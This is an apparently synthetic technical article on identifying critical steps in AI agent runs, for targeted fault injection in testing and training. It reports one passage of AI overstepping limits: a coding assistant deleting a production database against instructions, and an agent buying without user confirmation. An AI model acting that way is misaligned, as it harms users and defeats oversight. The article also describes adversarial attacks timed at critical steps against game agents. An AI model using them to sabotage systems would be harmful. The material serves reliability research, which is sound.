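# Which steps of an agent's run are critical, and how to aim faults at them

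## Agents, faults and critical steps

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result of each action. Many current agents are language models with access to tools, which are functions that search a database, edit a file, send a message or move money. Tools fail in ordinary use, so developers make them fail on purpose to test how an agent responds or to train it to respond better. A long task may take dozens of steps, and for most of them a failure may require only a second attempt. A critical step is one at which a different action, or a fault, would greatly change the expected result. Researchers disagree on how to identify critical steps, and therefore on where to place deliberate faults.

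### How an agent works

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes a loop in which the agent receives a possibly incomplete observation of the world and picks an action. The world changes, and the loop starts again.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) use the video game Pong to show that some steps matter more than others. The observation is the screen, the actions move a paddle up or down, and the reward is a point. Which way the paddle moves may make no difference while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct itself, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is very close.

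A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and writes its reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a request to look up a customer by email address. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before it writes again. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, record a run as the user's query, repeated cycles of reasoning, action and observation, and the final answer. This pattern is called ReAct. One cycle is a step and the whole sequence is a run, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "episode". The successful trip-planning runs that Wu and colleagues collected as training examples averaged 9.2 tool calls.

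### State, policy, value and entropy

The state is everything that affects what happens next. In Pong, it consists of the positions and movements of the ball and paddles. For a language-model agent, *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the environment (such as the contents of a shop's database), the history of the interaction and the task prompt. The agent can read the prompt and the history directly, but it sees the database only through its tools, so two states can look identical to the agent and still lead to different results.

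An agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each with its own probability. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, therefore multiplies the probabilities of a tool call's tokens to get the probability of the whole call.

Value measures how well things stand. Stanford's *0. RL Basics* gives the usual definition of the value of a state, the expected future reward if the agent starts there and follows its policy:

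V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed as a and the policy in charge from then on. Averaging the action values by the policy's probabilities gives back the value of the state:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

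Tool-using tasks often have a single reward at the end, 1 if the task ends well and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 1, value is the chance that the task ends well, which depends on both the agent and the task. A wrong action has a higher Q for an agent that reliably notices its own mistakes than for a careless one, so a step may be critical for one agent but not for another.

Entropy describes how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the choices, whatever those choices are worth. The formula, in the form that *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) gives for a distribution p over actions, is

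H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With natural logarithms, four equally likely actions have an entropy of about 1.39. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.17, and it is zero if one action is certain. When people call an agent confident, they usually mean that this entropy is low.

### The refund agent

The example used throughout is an agent that handles a customer's refund request to a shop in four steps. It finds the customer's record, chooses between two orders that both match the complaint, issues the refund and confirms by email. The numbers are illustrative, and "value" means the chance that the task ends well.

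| Step | Choice | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the customer | One search method | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| | Another search method | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| B. Choose the order | Right order | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| | Wrong order | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| C. Pay (after the right order) | Right amount | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Wrong amount | 0.01 | 0 |
| D. Confirm by email (after the right amount) | One wording | 0.5 | 0.96 |
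| | Another wording | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The values are consistent with the formula for V(s). Before step B, the agent's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80, which is also the value of both search methods at step A. Before step C, it is 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.95, which is the value of having chosen the right order. The wrong order has a value of 0.45 because the agent might still discover and correct the mistake.

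The table describes the agent's own choices. A fault instead changes what a tool does or returns, and the agent then has to respond. For example, the customer search might time out or return somebody else's record. Both faults affect the same step, but they may not do the same damage.

### Breaking tools on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults and observing the effect, and it is much older than language models. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it from early techniques that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory, through tools for distributed software, to chaos engineering, in which companies inject controlled faults into live services. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) bases a test of language-model agents on Netflix's version of chaos engineering. The test covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping,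 including tools that process returns.

Faults are usually injected by a layer of software between the agent and its tools, which intercepts each call and either passes it on or interferes with it. Engineers distinguish a fault, the underlying cause, from a failure, the wrong behaviour visible from outside. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) keep to that distinction in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* and point out that a tool server's failure is an external fault from the agent's side. Their injector, built for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has separate settings for what goes wrong, how long it lasts and where it applies. A fault can affect a single call, persist until somebody repairs the tool, or come and go.

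Some faults produce an error message, and others leave no sign in the tool's reply. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an airline example in which the agent asks to change a reservation, the injector suppresses the change, and the tool still returns "success". The agent could discover the problem only by checking the reservation afterwards. Quiet faults like this are harder to catch. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested six models, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the experimenter had broken nothing, so both rates overstate how often they caught the fault.

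Faults also differ in when they occur relative to the action they disturb. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) places some errors before a write to GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and others after the write has taken effect. The agent may receive an error in both cases even though GitLab's records differ, so the benchmark checks the resulting files and issues as well as the agent's account of them.

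### Why placement matters

If only three steps in a 40-step run could change the result, a tester who injects one fault at a random step has a 3/40 chance, or 7.5%, of hitting one of them, and needs about 13 runs on average to do so. From the other runs, the tester learns that the agent survives faults at unimportant steps, but learns little about the steps the task depends on.

Many benchmarks avoid choosing a step by giving every tool call the same chance of a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses this design and notes that longer tasks are therefore more likely to have at least one fault. At 10% per call, a 40-call run has at least one fault 98.5% of the time and four on average, but any particular step is fault-free in nine runs out of ten. When a run with four faults fails, the score alone does not show which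 one caused the failure.

Zhou and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a fault's position matters. They removed messages at different stages of systems in which several language-model agents work together. On administrative tasks, two of their three workflow designs still succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs when the lost message carried a tool's result back to the agents. Success fell to zero when the loss came later, as one agent handed its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. The third design kept 94.4% to 100% success at that late stage, mainly because the evidence could arrive by another path. The damage therefore depends on both the stage and whether the agents can get the missing information some other way.

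Games show a similar concentration. Grushin and colleagues defined an agent's safety margin at each moment as the number of random moves in a row it could make before its expected loss passed a set limit, and they estimated this number. In the Atari game Beamrider, the smallest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. This result may not carry over to language-model agents, because a game agent acts many times a second and can seldom ask again.

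Language-model agents recover from many faults. In *ReliabilityBench*, agents using the ReAct pattern recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met at one of the test's settings. In the later experiments of *AgentFaultBench*, two stronger models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude, completed every recoverable case observed, without the recovery advice that helped the older GPT-4o mini. As agents improve, testers will probably learn nothing from a larger share of carelessly placed faults.

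Chance variation between runs also makes a fault's effect hard to measure. Kraishan fired a single fault in each run, typically at about the third tool call, and compared the final state with that of a run without faults. Without a fault, a second run of the same task matched the first one's final state in only 63.3% of cases. Recovery fell clearly below that level, to 39.9%, when a tool was missing, but the effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Some faults never fired because the agent did not call the affected tool. The faults were mostly early and later calls worked normally, so the small effects do not show that the same faults would be harmless near the end of a task.

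The effect of how long a fault lasts can easily be mistaken for the effect of where it occurs. Iannillo and colleagues saw the average task score fall from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under faults, but about 91% of those faults were permanent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) places its standard timeout on the first tool call. Recovery accuracy was 47.7% when the error occurred once and 14.6% when it could recur on retries, up to three times in total. A fair comparison of two positions has to use the same kind of fault with the same duration.

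### Testing an agent and training it

A test uses faults to probe the agent without changing it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% under faults scores 0.75. A fault that ruins the run is useful in a test because it exposes a weakness.

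Training updates the agent's policy after each batch of runs, so the agent also learns from any faults in those runs. It learns little from a run in which a fault makes success impossible. Wu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a fixed chance that each tool call would return an "unavailable" error, then tested it with working tools. Error rates up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the final success rate dropped clearly. They attribute the drop to a shortage of successful runs to learn from.

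Chen and colleagues limit that risk by disturbing at most half of the runs and keeping the tasks solvable. They make the disturbances harder and more common only once the success rate on disturbed runs is within five percentage points of the rate on clean runs. On a retail test with noise, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.4%, compared with 31.8% when trained with the same algorithm but without the disturbances. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a much larger model from the Chinese company Meituan. Training with noise raised the score on a noisy version of the agent benchmark VitaBench from 13.3 to 20.5, but the score on the clean version only from 28.6 to 29.3. Both schemes mix tool faults with unclear or contradictory user requests, so the gains cannot be attributed to tool faults alone.

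A step may also stop being critical during training, once the agent has learned to recover from a fault there. A list of critical steps made at the start of training can therefore go out of date.

### Four views and three questions

On the first view, a step is critical when the available actions differ widely in value. This difference is called the value spread. On the second, a step is critical because of its place in the task, for example as a state that most successful runs pass through or one after which runs take different paths. On the third, a step is critical when the agent cannot undo what it does there. On the fourth, a step is critical when changing it changes the result. Researchers can check this by replay, in which they restore a saved state, change one thing and run the agent to the end. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses a similar method in training.

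The views often identify the same step as critical, but they differ on three questions. One is whether an agent's confidence reveals its critical steps. If a developer has the model's probabilities, entropy takes almost no computation, whereas replay requires extra runs for every step. But entropy contains no information about value, so any link between entropy and value has to come from how the agent learned to behave.

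Another question is whether the critical steps of language-model agents are the actions with lasting effects outside the agent (writes, payments and deletions). Rabanser and colleagues cite two accidents in which such an action did the harm: a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. But the trouble may start before the harmful action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 88 failed runs back to their origins and found that in 37 of them the trouble began before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive, by a median of three steps.

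The last question is whether aiming faults at critical steps reveals more about an agent, or trains it better, than placing them at random. The arithmetic of the 40-step run suggests that aiming is better, provided the tester can find the critical steps without too much effort. But random placement can already work, since the training results above came from it.

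## First view: a step is critical when its actions differ in value

If all the actions available to an agent at some step have the same value, its choice there doesn't affect its chance of success. If the values differ, changing the choice at that step alone can lower its chance of success by at most the difference between the best action's value and the worst's. A developer who knew this difference for every step would know where a wrong choice could do harm.

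The same calculation can score and rank steps in Pong, driving and refunds without any knowledge of the task. It assumes, as part of the definition of value, that the agent follows its usual policy after the step being scored.

### Measures of value spread

The action gap comes from an attempt to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their estimates of value are still far off. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with only two actions and defined the gap as

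g(s) = |Q\*(s,1) − Q\*(s,2)|

where Q\* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate can go wrong only if at least one estimate is off by half the gap or more. A large gap therefore tolerates poor estimates. With a tiny gap the agent may well choose wrongly, but it loses almost nothing, or as Farahmand put it on a slide for the paper, "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!"

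Farahmand turned this into a bound on the agent's loss. If the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ, the loss is at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates. With ζ = 1, estimates that are ten times as accurate make the bound a hundred times smaller. Farahmand left the case of more than two actions to later work. In that case, the action gap is the value of the best action minus that of the second best.

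Other researchers subtract the value of the worst action instead, which gives the range:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses the range to decide when to give advice. In its experiments, a trained agent watches a beginner play and may suggest an action only a fixed number of times, so it saves its suggestions for states with a large range. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was. They computed it from the trained teacher's values, so it measured the situation rather than the learner's confidence.

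Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one:

max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a)

Here n is the number of actions. The result is the expected loss from acting at random instead of optimally, and a state is critical if this loss exceeds a chosen threshold.

In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2019) describe a state's criticality as a number between 0 and 1, proportional to the variance of Q\* over all available actions. They imagined a human trainer telling the learner how critical a situation is without telling it what to do, as a driving instructor might by saying "watch out".

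Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, reach the variance from another direction. Before the agent acts, the final result R is uncertain, partly because the agent could take any of several actions and partly because of everything that happens later. The choice of an action removes some of that uncertainty, and they define the importance of a state as the amount removed:

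SI(s) = Var(R | s) − E[ Var(R | s,a) ] = Var( Q(s,a) )

At step B of the refund task, the agent chooses between two orders. Its chance of success is 0.95 after choosing the right order and 0.45 after choosing the wrong one, so an agent that picked either with equal probability would succeed 70% of the time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the result is 0.21 before the choice. After the choice, it is 0.0475 for the right order and 0.2475 for the wrong one, or 0.1475 on average. The reduction is 0.0625, which is exactly the variance of the two values 0.95 and 0.45. Karino and colleagues also give all actions equal weight, so their measure equals the plain variance of the action values.

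They then label the top 10% of states as critical and have the learning agent take the best action it knows there 95% of the time, while it explores more elsewhere. In a maze with a single gap between two cliffs, the measure was highest at the gap, and the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. In the Atari game Breakout, the measure was high while the paddle still had to reach the ball and dropped once the paddle was certain to hit it.

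With three or more actions, the measures can differ widely. Suppose the refund agent had to choose among three orders with values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10. The action gap is 0.01 and the range is 0.85. If a fault makes the best order unavailable, the agent can choose the second-best, so the gap is the value lost. The range is the most that could be lost if a fault could push the agent towards any of the three.

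### How bad a mistake is and how likely it is

All of these measures ignore how often the agent takes each action. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting the variance by the agent's own probabilities. In the notation used here, that gives

Var_π(s) = Σ π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

Steps A and D of the refund task (the search and the confirmation email) score zero on every measure, because their options have equal values. The scores for choosing the order and paying are:

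| Measure | B. Choose the order | C. Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Range (here equal to the action gap) | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Best minus average | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Plain variance | 0.0625 | 0.2304 |
| Policy-weighted variance | 0.0525 | 0.0091 |

Payment is by far the more critical step on the three unweighted measures. When the calculation is weighted by the agent's probabilities, however, the choice of order scores almost six times as high as the payment.

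When there are only two actions, the plain variance is a quarter of the squared range, so it depends only on how bad a mistake would be. The policy-weighted variance is p(1 − p) times the squared range, where p is the probability of the mistake. This factor is 0.21 at step B, where p is 0.3, but only 0.0099 at step C, where p is 0.01, so step C has the lower policy-weighted variance despite its larger range. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a study of tool-using agents trained over many turns, uses the same factor as the variance of a right-or-wrong choice, such as which entry to drop when the agent's memory is full. The factor is largest when the agent is right half the time and falls to zero when it is always right or always wrong.

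In 1,000 refunds, the agent would choose the wrong order about 300 times and lose about 150 successful results. It would pay the wrong amount about 7 times and lose nearly all of those runs. A developer who wants to know where the agent loses most of its tasks should look at step B. A tester who plans to force a mistake has more reason to look at step C, because the fault makes the mistake happen however rare it was before. If the agent is trained on its own attempts, a batch of 16 attempts at step C has an 85% chance of containing no wrong amounts, so the learner would usually have nothing to compare.

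Spielberg and Azaria illustrate the weighting with a car on a straight, empty road. A sudden turn would put the car into a wall, but most other actions are harmless, so the plain variance may be low. If nine of ten possible actions have value 1 and the other has value 0, the range is 1 and the plain variance is 0.09. The weighted variance is 0.25 for a learner that swerves half the time, but about 0.001 for a driver that swerves once in a thousand times. Weighting therefore solves the problem only for bad drivers, and gives the step a score near zero for a good one.

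The weighted measure also changes as the agent learns. Spielberg and Azaria compare a novice basketball player with a professional when each has a chance at a three-point shot. The moment is less critical for the novice, who will probably miss anyway. The unweighted measures can change during training too, since the values depend on the agent's skill.

Torrey and Taylor's experiments suggest that the likelihood of a mistake deserves some weight. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give a beginner 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The beginner usually learned somewhat faster when the teacher saved its advice for states with a large range of action values than when it gave advice from the start. However, Torrey and Taylor reported the best of ten thresholds for each pairing of teacher and learner, which favours the saved advice. In every pairing they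 report for the game, the beginner learned faster still when it announced its next action and the teacher intervened only if the range was large and the action was wrong. A teacher that uses the range alone gives some of its advice in states where the beginner would have acted correctly anyway.

### Aiming disturbances at game-playing agents

Researchers have also used value spread to choose which steps to attack. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Earlier attacks on game-playing agents altered every frame the agent saw. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tried to do the same damage while altering fewer frames.

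A game of L steps has 2^L possible schedules of attack, far too many to try, so they used a rule of thumb. For an agent whose network outputs a probability for each action, they computed

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

and altered the frame whenever c(s) reached a threshold β. A lower threshold means more attacks. For an agent whose network outputs values instead, they first converted the values to probabilities with the softmax function,

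p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/T)

where the sum runs over all actions b, and then took the same difference. The number T, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in value show up as differences in probability. Lin and colleagues set it to 1. At each chosen frame, they searched for a small change to the image that would switch the agent from its most preferred action to its least preferred one. In their Pong example, a change at frame 84, as the ball approached the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. A change at frame 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score.

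They tested the rule on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand. Each game had one agent that outputs values, trained with the DQN algorithm, and one that outputs probabilities, trained with A3C. On average, attacks on 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacks on every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

The result shows that most of the altered frames in a constant attack are unnecessary. It doesn't show whether the rule found the best quarter of the steps, or even a better quarter than random selection would have, because the rule was compared only with attacking every step. For the A3C agents, c(s) also contains no values. Lin and colleagues reason that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when all actions are equally good, so the rule uses the agent's confidence as a proxy for differences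 in value.

Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, made the missing comparisons. They trained a second agent whose only decision at each step is whether to attack. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus a fixed penalty for each attack, so it learns to concentrate its attacks on the steps where they do the most damage. They then tested the probability-gap rule and a random schedule with the same share of steps attacked. The table shows the victim's average score over ten games, where a lower score means a more effective attack.

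| Game | Steps attacked | Random steps | Probability-gap rule | Learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 15.4 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,292 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 978 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 8,981 | 3,495 | 446 |

The gap rule did more damage than random attacks in all four games, which is good evidence that value spread helps identify where to strike. In Pong, the victim scored 18.4 without attacks, so random attacks on 3.9% of the steps hardly affected it, while the gap rule turned a clear win into a clear loss. But the learned attacker did more damage than the rule in every game, often by a large factor. The steps it chose were spread over small, medium and large probability gaps, so many damaging steps do not count as critical under the rule.

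The learned attacker in the table trained for 200 million frames, as many as the victim. With a twentieth of that training, it clearly beat the simple rules in Pong and Riverraid and roughly matched them in the other games. Even in Riverraid, the rules were stronger when the attacker could disturb fewer than about 20% of the steps. A tester with limited compute may reasonably prefer a simple rule.

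### Showing people the critical moments

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people. They use value spread to choose which moments to show a person who has to judge the agent, because that person cannot watch everything it does.

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) built short video summaries of agents playing Pac-Man. Their program ran 50 simulated games, ranked the states by range and kept five clips of 40 consecutive states around the highest-ranked ones. They summarized three agents of different quality, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose which agent they would like to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. Every participant saw every type of summary.

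In an experiment with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the beginning of play, and 2.4 times as high as with clips from random moments. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the comparison between the middle agent and the best one. In another experiment with 48 participants, the odds were 3.1 times as high as with random clips, and the advantage held across all the comparisons.

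That experiment also tested a version that avoids showing several similar states. On the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, it raised the odds of a correct choice by a further factor of 4.2. Similarly, a tester who always aims faults at the highest-scoring steps may test the same situation many times. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in both experiments.

Huang and colleagues asked whether critical states help people decide when to trust an agent. In their first study, 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, split into six groups, judged agents that play Pong. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, most of which contained an error such as a missing state or a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the agent wins 95% of its games. Participants clearly lowered their ratings when the agent took a wrong action in a critical state, but not when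 the set lacked a critical state. Almost half of the participants who saw a fully correct set still chose to take control in critical states.

The main study had 60 participants and two trained driving agents with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Each participant judged both agents after seeing ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving. The researchers chose the critical states from the 10% with the largest gap between the best action's value and the average action value, and grouped similar states to avoid repetition. Participants who saw critical states said they would take control from the worse agent more often than from the better one, a statistically significant difference that did not appear in the other two groups. They also gave the worse agent lower trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

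Both sets of experiments support the idea that high-spread moments reveal more about an agent's quality than random ones. They are indirect evidence about where to place faults, because they involved no injected faults and the agents only had to steer or move through a maze.

### What the measures depend on

A value spread is a reliable measure of criticality only if the agent's value estimates are accurate. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has not learned to stop at red lights. It would assign similar values to stopping and driving on, so a measure based on those values would not mark the step as critical. Amir and Amir make the same point about weak agents, which may not recognise the states that people consider important. Yu and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that has learned every value with the wrong sign and therefore always takes the worst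 action. A large gap in its estimates still triggers an attack, but the attack can only leave its score unchanged or improve it.

Using another agent's values is not a reliable remedy. Yu and colleagues computed both the disturbances and the scores from a substitute agent, trained in the same way from a different random start, and found that none of the methods clearly beat random attacks except in Pong. This may be partly because many of the disturbances failed to fool the victim.

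The size of a measured gap also depends on how the network learned. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, added a parameter-free layer to two standard types of value network and tested them on 57 Atari games. The layer does not change the learning algorithm, but it increased the action gaps and made the networks overestimate values much less. A threshold tuned on one network may therefore select too many or too few steps on another.

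Lin and colleagues' rule also requires choosing a softmax temperature, T. At T = 1, the refund agent's choice of order scores 0.24 and the payment 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would select neither. At T = 0.1, the scores are 0.99 and almost 1, and the same threshold selects both. The temperature can also change which step scores higher. Suppose the agent had two equally good ways to pay the right amount and one way to pay the wrong one. At T = 1, the payment would score 0.26, slightly above the 0.24 for the choice of order. At T = 0.1, it would score 0.50, far below 0.99, because the two good actions share the probability. The raw range avoids this problem.

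The condition about the agent's usual policy is a serious restriction. In a small example by Yu and colleagues, an optimal agent makes three left-or-right decisions, and an attacker may reverse two of them. At the first decision, both directions have a value of 0.81, so by the argument at the start of this section a mistake there does no harm. However, one direction leads to a part of the tree where a single later mistake lowers the final reward from 1 to −10. The attacker's best plan is therefore to reverse the first decision and then the last. An attacker using the gap rule skips the first decision because its gap is zero and reverses the other two, which leaves the agent with a final reward of −1.

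Value spread measures the effect of departing from the agent's policy once and then following it again. If a tester injects several faults in a run, or if one fault also disturbs later calls, a step with no spread can still contribute to a later failure. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues' second tactic used planned sequences of disturbances to steer an agent into a chosen state. When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, the tactic succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

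Tool faults raise another difficulty because they change what happens after the agent's choice. The altered images in the game experiments do damage by changing the choice itself, and value spread measures how much damage that can do. Step A of the refund task has no spread, but a search that returned somebody else's record could send the money to the wrong customer. By Spielberg and Azaria's definition, a state with only one available action has a criticality of zero, even though a fault in that action could ruin the run. For tool faults, the relevant comparison is between the value after a correct result and the value after a faulty one.

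### Language models and the missing list of actions

Each formula is computed over a list of actions. Pac-Man has at most four moves, and researchers can approximate continuous movements with a finite list. Huang and colleagues divided the steering angle into 200 actions, and Karino and colleagues sampled 1,000 random actions for a simulated walking robot. A language model's next action, however, can be any text, and random text would almost never form a valid tool call.

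The range is the measure most affected by which actions are on the list. Amir and Amir warn that it may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. In the refund task, the search step has a range of zero if the list contains only the two search methods. But if the agent already has access to the payment tool, it could also pay a random customer immediately, an action with a value near zero. Adding that action to the list raises the range at step A to about 0.80. An agent with powerful tools can do something disastrous at almost any step, so a range over all its possible actions would mark nearly every step as critical.

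One solution is to let the model supply the list. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, studied agents that answer factual questions with a search engine and a browser. At a given state they sample alternative actions from the model, continue each one to the end and compute the standard deviation of the final rewards:

C(s) = std over a ~ π(·|s) of R(take a in s, then continue greedily)

"Greedily" means that the model always writes its most likely next token, so its later choices add no randomness. Of the 294 states produced from 70 questions, more than half had almost no effect on the reward, and about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 0.4 means that 80% of the sampled actions succeeded and 20% failed, or the reverse. The study offers direct evidence that value spread is concentrated in a few steps for language-model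 agents as well as for game players, at least in question answering, where the agent mostly reads and has little chance to break anything.

Sampling actions from the model changes what the number measures, because the agent's probabilities now determine which actions appear. The result is a policy-weighted spread, with the same weakness at steps like the payment. Ten samples at step C would miss the wrong amount 90% of the time, making the step seem harmless. Sampling also leaves out actions that the agent would take only after a misleading tool result, and these may matter most to someone testing faults. A single greedy continuation shows only one possible future, whereas Q is an average over many.

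More continuations bring the estimate closer to Q, but they require more runs and still leave some noise. If two actions both succeed 80% of the time and a developer tries each one ten times, the measured success rates will differ by 0.14 on average, even though the true spread is zero. The difference between the best and worst measured rates grows with more candidate actions. Running every alternative to the end is a form of replay, the method behind the fourth view. Shen and colleagues found it too computationally demanding for routine training and used entropy instead.

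Another shortcut is to measure how much the sampled actions differ from one another, without extra runs to see how each one ends. *DiVeR* (2026) does this for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. It samples several candidate movements from the model and scores the step by the variance of their internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode them in the network. The candidates lie close together while the arm moves through empty space and spread out just before it grasps an object. The score requires no labels for individual steps, and *DiVeR* uses it in training a verifier, a separate model that chooses among candidate actions.

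But how different two actions look doesn't determine how much they differ in value. The refund agent's two search methods might look quite different, although neither is better. Refunds of 50.00 and 500.00 differ by a single character, but one can be a much better action than the other.

A learned step-value model can estimate the missing values. Developers train it on finished runs to predict the chance of success from the history so far and a proposed action. It can score many candidates without running any of them to the end, which makes the range and the variance practical to compute again. Someone must still supply the candidates, and the model can be wrong in the same ways as a game agent's value network. As a rough standard based on Farahmand's reasoning, a model whose predictions may each be off by 0.1 can reliably rank two actions only when their true values differ by more than 0.2.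 The model is also likely to be least accurate for rare and harmful actions, such as paying the wrong amount, because the finished runs contain few examples of them.

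## Second view: a step is critical because of its place in the task

To compute value spread, a developer has to estimate how each action will turn out. Under the second view, the developer needs only a map of how the agent gets from one state to another. A few states stand out on that map because most routes to success pass through them (bottlenecks) or because runs divide there into clearly different futures (branching points).

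The idea comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns reusable skills, such as reaching a door, as well as single actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of that field, gives a doorway and a key as examples of bottlenecks, since reaching either one opens up a new region of states. Researchers wanted bottlenecks as subgoals for learning, but their methods for finding them also apply to choosing where to place faults.

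### Finding bottlenecks

In 2001, McGovern and Barto proposed comparing successful runs with failed ones and picking the states that are common in the successes and rare in the failures. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in the next room, and in half of its 20 runs it never leaves the first room. The door is such a state because it appears in all ten successful runs and none of the failed ones, while the starting state appears in all 20.

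Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, point out that this method can't start until the agent has succeeded at least once, and typically needs many more successes. The method also misses bottlenecks that are not on the way to the current goal. And it can lead us to aim faults at steps that don't affect the result. If most failed refund runs break off early, the confirmation email will appear almost only in successful runs, even though its wording makes no difference to the result.

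*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) finds bottlenecks from how states connect, not from which runs succeeded. The agent maps which states lead to which others, and an algorithm treats the links as pipes with limited capacity. The algorithm finds the minimum cut between two states, which is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate them. That total equals the largest possible flow between the two states. The states at the ends of the cut links are the bottlenecks.

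Şimşek and Barto instead used betweenness, a measure of how many shortest routes pass through a state v:

B(v) = Σ [ σ_st(v) / σ_st ] · w_st

The sum runs over all pairs of a starting state s and a destination t other than v. Here σ_st is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight. If every weight is 1, the score depends only on the layout of the map. A developer can instead give more weight to routes that end in success. Şimşek and Barto chose as subgoals the states that score higher than their immediate neighbours.

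### Two rooms and a door

Suppose the left room has states A, B and C, the right room has E, F and G, and a door, D, connects C to E. Within each room, every state links directly to the other two. All weights are 1, and each pair of states counts once.

| State | Pairs whose shortest route passes through it | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| D (the door) | 3 states on the left × 3 on the right | 9 |
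| C or E (beside the door) | 2 others in the same room × 4 states beyond | 8 |
| A, B, F or G | None | 0 |

The minimum cut also falls at the door. Removing one link on either side of D separates the rooms, whereas isolating A requires removing two.

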